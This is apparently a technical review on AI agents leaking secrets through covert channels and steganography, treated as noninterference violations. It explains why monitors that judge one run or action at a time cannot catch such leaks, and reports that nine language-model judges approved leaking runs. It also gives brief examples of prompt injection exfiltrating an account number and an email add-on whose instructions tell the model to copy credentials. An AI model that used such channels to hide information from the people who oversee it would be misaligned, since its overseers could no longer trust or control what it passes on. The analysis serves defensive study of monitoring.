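# Covert channels and steganographic leakage by AI agents as hyperproperty violations

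## Secrets, observers and the channels between them

A covert channel is a way of passing information that a system's designers did not intend for communication. Security researchers have studied covert channels since the early 1970s, at first on computers shared by different customers' programs. Such channels can now also arise in AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that read a user's mail, calendar or files, operate software tools and write to other people or other agents. An agent often reads more than it is allowed to pass on. It can give away a fact without stating it, through its choice of words, the layout of a list, the order of its actions, something it leaves in shared storage, or the timing of its replies.

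An agent that leaks a secret violates noninterference, the requirement that what an outsider sees stay the same when only the secret changes. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, meaning a requirement on the set of all runs of a system rather than on each run alone. A reviewer who checks transcripts one at a time can therefore find nothing wrong with any of them even though the agent is leaking the secret.

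### A scheduling assistant

A run, or trace, is one complete execution of an agent, consisting of its inputs, actions and outputs in order. The observer is whoever sees the agent's public outputs. The secret is information that the agent has read but the observer is not allowed to learn. The inputs include permitted information, which the task allows the agent to reveal. Security researchers call the release of this information declassification.

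*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these parts with a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting next week and lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why she is busy. Suppose she is free on Tuesday at 10:00 and Thursday at 15:00, and busy all Wednesday. Her colleagues may learn all of that, but not whether the Wednesday block is a job interview.

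Now suppose the assistant lists Tuesday first when the block is an interview and Thursday first otherwise. Both messages are true and polite, and both list exactly the free slots. But a colleague who knows the rule can infer the secret from the order of the days.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a sender of this kind by a table of probabilities Q(z | s), where Q(z | s) is the chance that the sender emits message z when its private state is s. The probabilities reflect everything that affects the message, from the prompt to any selection among drafts, but the table doesn't specify how the program produces the message. For the assistant, s consists of the free slots and the reason for Wednesday's block. The leak is a difference in probabilities between two rows whose states have the same free slots but different reasons.

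Two possible orders can carry at most one bit, and they carry exactly one if the colleague thought an interview as likely as not before reading the message. If she had put the chance at one in ten, she would learn about 0.47 bits on average from the same rule, because she was less uncertain to begin with. A looser rule leaks less. With even odds beforehand, an assistant that puts Tuesday first in 80% of interview weeks and 20% of other weeks leaks about 0.28 bits per message, which still adds up over many weeks with different secrets.

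These figures depend on what the observer sees and what she already knows, so any claim that an agent does or does not leak must state both. A colleague whose calendar program sorts all offers by date learns nothing from the order in which the assistant wrote them, because she never sees it. A colleague who sees the order but doesn't know the rule also learns nothing from the first message, though she might work out the rule if she later hears how the user spent a few of those Wednesdays.

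### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described the general problem of running an untrusted program on confidential data while preventing it from passing the data to anyone except its caller. He called the caller the customer and the untrusted program the service. The customer worries that the service will transmit the data to the service's owner.

Lampson pointed out that a service that leaks generally leaves no sign of it, whereas one that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong outputs as evidence for a complaint. His list of possible leaks ranges from crude ones, such as a service with memory keeping the data until the service's owner calls it, to very faint ones, such as a service varying its load on the machine while another program detects the change in speed.

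Lampson's best-known example is the bill that a service sends for its work. The service's owner must get a copy, so a service that has read the customer's data can leak some of it by encoding it in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A bill that can take any of 1,000 amounts, for example, carries at most about ten bits. Eliminating the leak requires what Lampson called masking, in which the customer, not the service, determines what goes into the channel. He observed that industrial purchase orders already work this way. The vendor publishes its rates, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor may refuse the job. Where masking is too burdensome, Lampson's fallback was to accept some leakage and bound it.

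*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits the bill example with learnt agents in place of ordinary programs. If the customer can judge only whether a bill looks roughly plausible and can no longer compute it herself, masking fails. She can then only limit the leak to the channel's capacity times the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of bits need not limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one fragment of a record rather than another, but a capable agent may use its single bit to leak the most damaging fact, such as a diagnosis or a likely loan default. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiments. He grants that limiting bits still limits harm when each bit of a long record accounts for only a little of it. His argument clearly applies to the job interview, where the whole secret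 is one bit.

### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described the other founding scenario in 1984. Two accomplices are in separate cells and can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden suspects they want to plan an escape, so he allows only messages he can read. The prisoners accept this condition and look for a way to hide their discussion of the escape in letters that seem harmless.

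In the case Simmons worked out, the letters are in plain language but carry extra bits that let the receiver check that they are genuine. Simmons later summarised the result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If a message has m bits of open text and r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use l of those r bits (l < r) to communicate secretly, but this reduces their protection against forgery to r − l bits. The open text does not change, so the warden gains nothing by reading it more carefully.

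Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the puzzle to Simmons's work on verifying nuclear arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's facilities that would report facts such as how many missiles were there, but not where they were. Each side had to consider whether the other's sensors could also leak the missiles' locations. In the scheduling assistant example, the free slots correspond to the count and the interview to the location. The bill, the treaty sensor and the assistant all have a legitimate message to send, and the message leaves some choice open.

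### Four ways for a secret to get out

The simplest way for an assistant to leak a secret is to state it openly, for example by writing that the user has a job interview on Wednesday. Anyone who reads that message and knows the policy can see the breach.

A covert channel carries information through something that nobody designed for that purpose. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls learning of one at a meeting about a secure operating system, just after finishing a mathematical proof that the system obeyed its access rules. A program with access to classified data could signal to a program without that access by using up the disk quota, which the second program could detect. The proof was sound, but the rules governed who could read which file and did not cover the disk quota.

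A side channel leaks information without anyone on the sending side intending it. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) gives the example of someone typing over a wireless network. An eavesdropper can see when the packets leave, and their timing follows the keystrokes. This leaks information about what was typed, because a typist moves from "k" to "a" faster than from "9" to "k". One such attack on remote logins cut the number of passwords to search by a factor of at least 250, a leak of about eight bits.

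Steganography hides a message inside another message that looks ordinary, whereas encryption hides what a message means but not the fact that someone sent it. According to Anderson, Margaret Thatcher apparently grew so tired of leaked cabinet papers that she had word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words, so that a leaked page would identify the minister who leaked it.

Writers disagree about what counts as a covert channel. Lampson kept the term for effects such as the load on the machine and counted the bill as a "legitimate" channel that the service abuses. Millen notes that later usage widened the term. He distinguishes covert channels, whose parties are forbidden to communicate at all, from information hiding, whose parties may communicate but only on subjects a censor allows. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) says that a covert channel in the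 narrow sense has a willing sender, while a side channel has a victim. The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise requires "two cooperating entities". But *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) treats side channels as those covert channels that an attacker can exploit without the secret holder's collusion.

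That last usage suits AI agents best because it lets us identify the mechanism before asking whether anyone cooperated. Under it, the order of the two slots is a covert channel because the order was not designed to carry the reason for a busy Wednesday. It is also steganography if someone arranged the pattern on purpose, or a side channel if nobody did.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, uses the official US definition, under which a channel is covert when a process uses it to transfer information in violation of the security policy. The same flow can therefore be a covert channel under one policy and authorised under another. If the user does not mind her colleagues knowing about interviews, the order of the slots reveals nothing forbidden. Gligor also observes that the concept is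 not useful where a program may already release the data openly. If an assistant can post the whole calendar to the team's chat, it can leak the data without a covert channel, so that open route should be closed first.

### Monitors that read and monitors that interfere

A passive monitor reads messages without changing them, and can keep a log and raise an alarm. An active monitor may also rewrite, delay or block messages. For the assistant, a passive monitor could scan outgoing invitations and flag suspicious ones for the user, while an active one might shuffle the slots in an invitation before it goes out.

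Anderson illustrates active monitoring with the American postal censors of the Second World War, who deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in the post and swapped loose stamps for others. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply came back, "is father dead or deceased?" The rewording kept the meaning for an ordinary reader but removed something the correspondents were evidently relying on. The reply also happened to alert the censor.

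Blocking belongs with the active measures, because a missing message changes what the observer sees and can inform her too. Many of the guards now built around AI agents are therefore active, since they inspect each tool call and permit or refuse it. Usage varies, though, and Anderson at one point counts a censor who merely allows or disallows whole messages as passive.

Simmons's warden has become the standard example of a passive monitor, and Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues use him that way, although the original warden also hoped to deceive the prisoners with forged messages. Their own passive monitor knows how often each private state occurs, how an honest sender would behave, which attacks to suspect and the exact distribution of the messages, but not which private state lay behind any particular message. In the assistant example, this monitor would know how often users have interviews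 and how often Tuesday comes first, but could not match one to the other.

### Leakage without intent

Whether the assistant leaks depends only on whether its messages vary with the secret, not on why they vary. They could vary for at least four reasons.

The dependence may be an accident. Both slots are equally good, so the word "interview" in the calendar text may be enough to tip the model towards the earlier one. Training may also have created the dependence. Schroeder de Witt points out that cooperative tasks usually allow many equally good conventions, and that which one a learning process settles on can depend on its random starting point or on quirks in the data. An outsider who cannot rerun the training is unlikely to be able to predict the result. Conventions can even form after training. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of agents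 came to signal a secret through feedback on a shared task, though nobody had given them a code and the sender had been told to keep the secret.

Injected instructions are another source. An attacker plants text in an email or document, and the agent reads it while working and follows it as though the user had written it. Finally, someone may have built or altered the agent to leak. Pandey, Jain and colleagues write that a guard that checks one action at a time cannot distinguish a harmless tie-break from an adversarial choice or an injected instruction.

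The definition of a leak covers all of these, so an auditor can establish a leak without proving a motive. A proven dependence therefore does not show that anyone planned it. Even the "honest" sender in the model of Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues is only a prescribed baseline, and they warn that its ordinary messages may already reveal private information. Intent does affect how much information leaks. Ge and colleagues treat collusion as the worst case for a channel's bandwidth, since a willing sender can use the channel's full capacity, whereas an accidental dependence is more likely to be weak.

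There is little evidence on how often real agents leak in this way when scheduling. Pandey, Jain and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, on a scheduling task in which only the hidden reason for a busy slot changed. They counted no leaks in 80 episodes, which puts the rate below 3.7% at 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a significant signal, but they found in the raw outputs that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. The signal came from a program counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ, so they discarded it. That is reasonable for the observer they had in mind, who sees which slots the assistant offers, any reason it attaches, the level of detail and the recipient, but not the order of the slots. A colleague who reads the message also sees the order and the wording, so an assistant that put Tuesday first whenever the hidden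 reason was an interview could have passed this test while revealing that reason to her.

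## Noninterference as a requirement on sets of runs

The scheduling assistant's leak can be detected only by comparing its messages from interview weeks with those from other weeks. Defining the fault exactly requires a distinction between rules about each run and rules about all of a system's runs together.

### Rules about single runs

A trace property is a requirement that one can check on each run alone, defined by the set P of acceptable runs. A system satisfies P when T ⊆ P, where T is the set of all runs the system can produce, so a single run outside P means the system fails. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. An auditor can check this rule by searching each run separately for a network write that follows a file read.

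This rule is a safety property, meaning that any run that violates it does so at some finite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. Once a network write has followed a file read, the run has broken the rule however it continues. A liveness property instead requires something good to happen eventually. An example is "every meeting request gets an answer", which no unfinished run can violate because the answer may still come. Many familiar rules for AI agents concern single runs. Pandey and colleagues, who devised the scheduling example, show that in their model the rules keeping an agent within its task, the user's consent and its delegated authority are all safety properties.

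### Rules about all the runs together

A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, each of which is the complete set of runs of one acceptable system. A system whose set of runs is T satisfies H when T ∈ H, so the test applies to T as a whole. One can rewrite any trace property P as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, but many hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property.

Clarkson and Schneider give an example that doesn't involve secrecy, a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs. A system with one three-second run can pass if its other runs take half a second each, but it fails if they take two seconds each, so the slow run alone doesn't show whether the system meets the limit.

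### Noninterference in symbols

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 for computers whose users hold different security clearances. SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, summarises it as requiring that no action in one part of a system can influence the outputs another part later receives.

Goguen and Meseguer test for noninterference by deleting the secret commands. For every run t, the system must also have a run t′ that contains no secret inputs and in which low-clearance users see exactly what they see in t. The definition applies to deterministic machines and protects only secrets that arrive as inputs. If the calendar is already in the assistant's memory at the start, there is nothing to delete, so an auditor who uses this definition has to count reading the calendar as an input.

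For agents it is more natural to compare two runs with different secrets. The Wednesday block always has some reason, and what matters is whether a different reason would have changed the message. Write low(t) for the public inputs of run t, and for the moment count the free slots among them. Write obs(t) for everything the observer sees. The requirement is then:

For all runs t and t′ in T, if low(t) = low(t′), then obs(t) = obs(t′).

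The formula requires two runs with the same public inputs to look the same to the observer. The secret does not appear in the formula because it may differ freely between the two runs.

Clarkson and Schneider discuss almost the same condition under the name observational determinism. If two runs start in states that a low-clearance user cannot tell apart, she must be unable to tell the runs apart either, so the system looks deterministic to her. This is stricter than the informal idea that changing only the secret changes nothing the observer sees. It also requires two runs with the same secret to look the same, which matters when an agent makes random choices.

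### Why noninterference is not a trace property

Two runs have the same request and the same free slots. In run a, the Wednesday block is an interview and the assistant lists Tuesday first. In run b, the block is an ordinary meeting and the assistant lists Thursday first.

A system whose only run is a satisfies the two-run requirement because a can only be compared with itself. The same holds for a system whose only run is b. If noninterference were a trace property P, both a and b would belong to P, so the system {a, b} would satisfy P too. But a and b have the same public inputs and look different to the observer, so {a, b} violates noninterference. Noninterference is therefore not a trace property. Pandey and colleagues give this proof and conclude that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot catch such a leak.

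This argument is open to the objection that no real assistant has only one run. It also fails for Goguen and Meseguer's original definition, under which a system containing only run a is in violation because it has no matching run without the secret input. Another argument avoids both problems. An assistant that always lists Tuesday first, whatever is in the calendar, leaks nothing, and neither does one that always lists Thursday first. The leaking assistant's interview runs are also runs of the Tuesday assistant, and its other runs are also runs of the Thursday assistant. Any run-by-run check that accepts both harmless assistants must therefore accept the leaking one.

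### Two runs as proof of a leak

Runs a and b together prove the leak, and Clarkson and Schneider extend safety to cover this case. In a safety hyperproperty, the bad thing is a finite set of finite runs, and any system that contains them violates the hyperproperty, whatever other runs it has. If k runs are always enough to show a violation, the hyperproperty is k-safety. The two-run form of noninterference is 2-safety, because adding runs to a system that has a and b does not remove the mismatch between them.

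Detecting a violation of some secrecy rules requires comparing more than two runs. Suppose a system splits a key into three shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and outputs one share per run. The rule is that its runs must not together reveal all three shares. Two runs alone cannot break this rule, but three runs that output different shares do, so it is a 3-safety property but not a 2-safety property.

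Clarkson and Schneider also prove that checking a k-safety hyperproperty on a system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of it running side by side. To check the assistant, one would give two copies calendars with the same free slots but different reasons, treat the pair as a single run, and look for a point where their messages differ. Earlier researchers had verified secure information flow by pairing a program with a copy of itself in this way, and the theorem covers their results as special cases.

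The assistant can leak information by staying silent. Suppose it answers when the block is an ordinary meeting but never answers when it is an interview. The version of observational determinism that Clarkson and Schneider formalise allows this, because it only requires the shorter view to match the beginning of the longer one. They also describe a stricter version for programs, which doesn't allow one run to finish while the other goes on forever. But that version is not a safety hyperproperty, since the silent run could always still finish with the same answer. For an agent, an auditor can avoid this problem by including a deadline in what the observer sees. "No answer by Friday" is a finite observation, so two runs that differ in it are enough to prove the leak.

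### Assistants that make random choices

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same calendar can lead to different messages. In the following cases, the free slots are always Tuesday and Thursday, and only the reason for the Wednesday block varies.

An assistant that orders the two slots by tossing a fair coin violates observational determinism, because two runs with the same public inputs can look different. Yet it leaks nothing, since Tuesday comes first half the time whatever the reason for the block. Pandey and colleagues treat observational determinism as too strict for agents that behave randomly, because it forbids harmless randomness along with leaks.

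Possibilistic noninterference compares the sets of possible observations instead. Every observation that is possible with one secret must also be possible with any other. The version that Clarkson and Schneider call generalized noninterference requires that, for any two runs t₁ and t₂, the system has a run t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. The coin assistant meets this requirement. If one of its runs has an interview and another lists Thursday first, it also has a run with both.

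A 90/10 assistant lists Tuesday first with probability 0.9 if the block is an interview and 0.1 otherwise. It also passes the possibilistic test, because either order can occur with either reason. But if the two reasons are equally likely beforehand, a colleague who knows these probabilities and guesses "interview" whenever Tuesday comes first will be right nine times in ten. Even if she initially thought the chance of an interview was only one in ten, seeing Tuesday first would raise it to one in two.

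Another weakness of the possibilistic test is that no finite collection of runs can show that an assistant fails it. Suppose an auditor has seen a thousand interview weeks, all with Tuesday first, and a thousand other weeks, all with Thursday first. The assistant would still satisfy the requirement if it had rare runs with the order reversed, and the auditor cannot rule those out. Clarkson and Schneider prove that possibilistic requirements of this type are never safety hyperproperties, so they cannot be 2-safety either.

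Probabilistic noninterference compares probabilities. In terms of the table Q(z | s) introduced earlier, the requirement is:

For every message z and any two private states s and s′ with the same free slots, Q(z | s) = Q(z | s′).

James Gray of the US Naval Research Laboratory formulated this kind of requirement in 1991. According to Clarkson and Schneider, researchers first added probability to system models to deal with covert channels and to connect information flow with information theory. Gray (1992) described a general model that covers both deterministic and probabilistic systems and gave two definitions of information-flow security within it.

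The 90/10 assistant fails this test. A 70/30 assistant passes because it lists Tuesday first with probability 0.7 whatever the secret is. It may favour Tuesday because colleagues tend to accept the earliest slot. The test allows such a preference as long as the secret does not affect it.

| Assistant | Observational determinism | Possibilistic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lists slots by date | passes | passes | passes |
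| Tuesday first exactly when the block is an interview | fails | fails | fails |
| Coin | fails | passes | passes |
| 90/10 | fails | passes | fails |
| 70/30 | fails | passes | passes |

Probabilistic noninterference falls outside 2-safety because proving a difference in probability can take more than two runs. In Clarkson and Schneider's model, a run can record the probability of each of its steps. Suppose the 90/10 assistant picks one of ten hidden drafts, each with probability one tenth. In interview weeks nine of the drafts put Tuesday first, and in other weeks only one does. Nine interview runs with Tuesday first show that the chance of that order is at least 0.9. Two ordinary runs with Thursday first show that the chance of Tuesday coming first in other weeks is at most 0.8. Together these runs prove the violation, and eleven is the fewest that can.

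Gray's probabilistic version of noninterference is a safety hyperproperty if the system has finitely many states, as he assumed, because some finite set of runs is then always enough to show any violation. It may not be one if the system has infinitely many states. Ordinary transcripts do not record the probabilities of an agent's choices, so in practice an auditor has to estimate them from repeated runs.

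### Permitted information

The assistant reads the free slots from the same private calendar as the reasons, so the slots are strictly speaking private too. A useful offer has to depend on them, which noninterference without exceptions would forbid. It would also forbid a login page from responding differently to right and wrong passwords.

Declassification makes room for such cases. Pandey and colleagues write hi(t) for the private context of run t, D for a function that extracts the permitted information from it, and α for a function that keeps only the parts of the output that matter to the policy. With low(t) now limited to the request and other public inputs, the requirement becomes:

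For all runs t and t′ in T, if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

For the assistant, D turns the calendar into a list of free and busy slots without the reasons. Two runs that agree on the request and on this list must look the same to the observer. In the probabilistic version, any two private states with the same value of D must give each observation the same probability, but states with different free slots may give it different probabilities.

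Pandey and colleagues prove that this requirement is a 2-safety hyperproperty for every choice of D and α. They also show that it is not a trace property if two runs could agree on the public inputs and the permitted information but differ in what α keeps. If α discards everything, no such pair exists and every system meets the requirement.

The mathematics does not determine where to draw the boundary. In the example, the user decides. Pandey and colleagues take D and α from the policy in force and warn that specifying them for realistic work can take substantial human judgment. *Privacy protocols* (Castiglione, Pavlovic and Seidel, 2019) calls privacy "first of all a political task", because a privacy policy has to balance public and private interests. In its example, a man's health record stays private even after he shares part of it. His criminal record is not private in principle, even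 if he manages to keep it secret, because protecting the public often requires sharing it.

The right boundary can also differ between observers. An employer might let a manager see the reasons for absences but show colleagues only free and busy times. The assistant would then need one D for messages to the manager and another for messages to colleagues, and an auditor would have to test each separately.

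A wrong boundary changes what counts as a leak. If D includes the category of each appointment, an assistant can reveal that the Wednesday block is medical and still pass. If D gives only the number of free slots, an ordinary offer becomes a violation, because two calendars with two free slots on different days would have to produce the same message. Mistakes in α can also hide a leak or make a harmless difference look like a violation. Leaving out the order of the slots would hide a leak through that order, while including a detail that the observer never sees would turn a harmless difference in that detail into an apparent violation.

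Even a well-chosen boundary does not guarantee that the observer learns nothing about the secret. In the 1970s the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should count as private only if no one can learn anything about the withheld data from the published data. Researchers eventually realised that this is impossible in general. Castiglione and colleagues explain why with the example of an anonymised database that links eating a lot of chocolate to heart attacks. If everyone knows that Alice eats a lot of chocolate, the database gives them evidence that she is at risk, even if it contains no record about her.

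The assistant faces the same limit. If colleagues know that a rival firm interviews on Wednesdays, a busy Wednesday may already make them suspect an interview. An assistant that satisfies noninterference relative to D reveals no more about the reason than the free/busy list does. To remove the suspicion, the user would have to let the assistant reveal less, for example by hiding that the whole day is busy, which might make scheduling harder.

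### The refinement paradox

Engineers often begin with a specification that leaves some choices open, then settle them in later versions. A refinement is a version that behaves only in ways the specification allows, so its runs form a subset of the specification's runs. Refinement preserves trace properties, because if every run in a set is acceptable, so is every run in any subset. It does not always preserve noninterference, a problem called the refinement paradox, which Jeremy Jacob described in 1989.

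Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement can break the possibilistic requirement, using a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. This system satisfies the requirement because its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit reveals the secret completely, yet it is a refinement of the first system, because the first system allows each of its runs.

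The instruction "list the free slots in any order" has the same weakness. It allows either order for both interviews and ordinary meetings. A programmer could have the program choose the order at random, which would be harmless. She could also have it put Tuesday first for interviews and Thursday first for everything else. An inspector who compares each message with the instruction will find both programs correct.

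With a language model, the same thing could happen through a change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Suppose that at its usual temperature the model puts Tuesday first in 51% of interview weeks and 49% of weeks without one, so the order reveals almost nothing. At temperature zero the model always takes the more likely option, so it puts Tuesday first in every interview week and Thursday first in all weeks without an interview. Each of these runs could have occurred at the usual temperature, but the order now reveals the reason.

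Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the requirement, so does every subset. Observational determinism is one of them, because any two runs of the refined system are also runs of the original and so look alike. Every safety hyperproperty is also closed under subsets, including the two-run requirement with D and α, so an assistant that provably satisfies that requirement still satisfies it after any refinement.

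Refinement can break possibilistic noninterference, because the property requires certain runs to exist and a refinement may remove them. Suppose a refinement removes the coin assistant's interview runs with Thursday first but keeps its ordinary runs with Thursday first. An observer who sees Thursday first can then rule out an interview. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition largely avoids the problem because it applies to deterministic machines, which have only one response to each sequence of inputs and so leave no choices for a refinement to resolve.

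Whether refinement preserves probabilistic noninterference depends on what the programmer may change. If the specification requires a fair coin, replacing the coin with the secret isn't a valid refinement because it changes the probabilities. A specification that only lists the possible orders leaves the probabilities open, so it doesn't rule out this replacement. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, the guarantee for finite-state systems extends to subsets of runs that themselves form a valid probabilistic system, but not to arbitrary subsets.

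A designer can avoid the paradox by making the visible output deterministic, for example by always listing slots by date, though this gives up harmless randomness. Otherwise she has to specify which choices later versions may settle and which must stay independent of the secret. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still calls the refinement of information-flow security an "old difficult task" and proposes a solution within a framework built on Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs. For an agent that chooses at random, a finding of probabilistic noninterference covers only the probabilities the auditor examined. A new model version, prompt or temperature can change those probabilities even if it makes no new messages possible, so the auditor would have to repeat the analysis.

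## Why no single transcript shows the leak

Proving a leak requires comparing runs, which guards that check one tool call at a time never do. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor limited to seeing one run at a time must either miss every leak that breaks the two-run requirement or stop some harmless runs. How much this matters in practice depends on how often sensible agents produce those harmless runs.

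### The argument step by step

The proof concerns the two-run requirement with permitted information and assumes that the monitor judges each run separately. The monitor can be a person, a set of rules or a language model. It may see the whole run, including the private calendar, but it cannot see what the agent would have written if the calendar had been different.

The proof also assumes that the monitor never flags a run that satisfies the requirement. Every run taken alone satisfies it, as runs a and b did earlier, so the monitor can never flag anything.

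The conclusion also holds under the definition an operator would more naturally use, where an alarm is false if the assistant that triggered it does not leak. Any message could come from a harmless assistant that sends it regardless of what is on the calendar. This definition also avoids the objection that the previous one makes every alarm false, since no single run can break a rule about pairs of runs.

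Taken literally, this reasoning applies even to a message that says "she has a job interview on Wednesday". An assistant could send that sentence every week regardless of the calendar, and it would leak nothing even in weeks when it was true. Nobody would deploy such an assistant, so users lose nothing if a filter blocks the sentence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a similar case, in which an injected email makes a summarising agent put the user's account number into a fetch request. The formal proof of the leak consists of two runs with the same email, different account numbers and different requests. Still, a reviewer who recognises the number in the first request has good reason to stop it. The order of the slots is harder to filter because many sensible assistants list Tuesday first.

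In the scheduling example, the leaking assistant's runs in interview weeks are identical to those of the assistant that always lists Tuesday first. A monitor that catches the leaking assistant in 80% of those weeks therefore also wrongly stops the harmless one in 80% of them.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to detect such leaks can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline in many different contexts, or compare runs while the agent works. A more sophisticated single-run monitor would not help. The designer could also prevent the leak by having the agent write each message from the permitted information alone.

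### Agents that choose at random

Pandey and colleagues prove a separate result for agents that make random choices, where the relevant requirement is probabilistic noninterference. Their monitor sees the public inputs, the permitted information and the message from one run, but not the reason for the busy block. For any message it might see, there is a safe agent that sends that message with the same nonzero probability whatever the reason, and a leaking agent that sends it with nonzero probability for at least one reason. The monitor can't tell the two agents apart from that message, so it either raises a false alarm about the safe agent or misses the leaking one.

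Suppose half of all weeks contain an interview. The 90/10 assistant from the previous section then puts Tuesday first in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of weeks, as often as the coin assistant does, so a message with Tuesday first is no evidence of which assistant wrote it. If a monitor also knew that the week contained an interview, the message would be weak evidence of a leak, because the 90/10 assistant is 1.8 times as likely as the coin assistant to put Tuesday first in such a week. If the monitor had thought the two assistants equally likely, it would now put the chance that this is the leaking one at about 64%. That justifies looking at more weeks, but an alarm at this point would also go off in half of the coin assistant's interview weeks.

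The theorem allows for every possible random agent. An operator who knows that her assistant is supposed to list slots by date can reasonably be suspicious the first time it lists Thursday ahead of an earlier day. But her suspicion depends on knowing how the honest assistant behaves, which she can't learn from the transcript alone.

Comparing runs does not give certainty either. Two runs of the coin assistant differ half the time, so a mismatch between an interview run and an ordinary run does not prove a leak. Pandey and colleagues point out that any finite sample fits both a safe agent and a leaking agent that behaves almost identically, which leaves only statistical detection. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in security tests, whose verdicts may depend on irrelevant details such as a random seed. Its remedy is to rerun each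 case unchanged, measure how many verdicts flip anyway, and count an influence only where it exceeds that rate.

A reviewer who inspects an agent's components before it runs can face the same ambiguity. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for sending email that has a harmless and a malicious version. Both use identical code, which sends whatever text the model has written, but they give the model different plain-language instructions. The harmless instructions prescribe a fixed template, while the malicious ones tell the model to copy a password or similar credential into the email. If a reviewer's evidence is the same for both versions, she cannot safely waive run-time checks for either. The theorem does not apply if she can tell the versions apart by reading the instructions, but it applies again if an attacker can reword them so that her method of reading misses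 the change.

### Schneider's limit on execution monitors

Pandey and colleagues do not claim that any ingredient of their proof is new. The most important one goes back to a result Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

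A mechanism that monitors a program as it runs knows only the steps taken so far. From this, Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for the mechanism to enforce it. Whether an execution is acceptable must depend on that execution alone. If the steps so far are unacceptable, no continuation may make them acceptable, because the program might halt at that point. Every unacceptable execution must be identifiable as unacceptable after finitely many steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties.

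Information flow fails the first condition because it is not a trace property. Schneider credits the proof to McLean, who acknowledged James Gray, who wrote the probabilistic definition, for pointing out the problem. *Safety versus Secrecy* (1999) draws the same contrast for a deterministic programming language, where some safety properties have a sound and complete monitor but secrecy has none.

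Schneider's theorem rules out a monitor that enforces noninterference exactly, but not one that catches some leaks without raising false alarms. The newer result rules that out too. A monitor with enough information can still enforce the rules about task, consent and delegated authority, which are safety properties.

The limit comes from the information available to a monitor, not from its intelligence. Schneider excluded compilers and theorem provers from his class of execution monitors because they examine a program's text and can work out what it would do in other executions. He left open how much power that information gives. It may give less for an AI agent than for an ordinary program because, as Li and colleagues remark, an add-on's code need not describe how the model will choose the add-on's inputs.

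### Nine language models as judges

Pandey and colleagues wrote a search program that finds the shortest pair of runs that breaks the requirement even though every action passes its local check. In the scheduling case, the agent collects the calendar, summarises it and reports a slot. It offers slot 10 when the hidden reason is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is an interview, although both slots are free in both runs.

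They then asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to approve or block each action separately. The ten scenarios differed in the slots, the hidden reason, the phrasing of the task and the order of the runs. Each model judged every scenario three times, for 30 trials per model. A trial counts as blocked if the model blocked at least one action in it.

For comparison, the judges also screened a harmless case, in which the agent offers the same slot in both runs, and an openly forbidden one, in which the agent follows an injected instruction to forward material to an outsider. Finally, each judge received the two leaking runs side by side. The table gives the number of trials, out of 30, in which each judge objected.

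| Judge | Leaking runs, action by action | Harmless runs | Forbidden forwarding | Leaking runs, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

All nine judges blocked the forbidden forwarding every time, so they were not simply lenient. Kimi's three objections to the leaking runs look like general caution, because it also objected to a harmless run. The theorem predicts that a judge who blocks the leaking runs will also block harmless runs that look the same. It did not predict that these judges would approve the leaking runs, and they blocked almost no runs of either kind.

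The side-by-side result is harder to interpret because Pandey and colleagues report no trials in which a judge saw two harmless runs together, so these numbers don't show how often the paired judge would raise a false alarm. A judge that objected to any difference would also score 30, and it would object to half of all pairs from the coin assistant. The 30 trials also provide evidence from only ten cases, because the models ran at temperature zero and the repetitions tested whether their answers were stable.

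### The survey of guardrails

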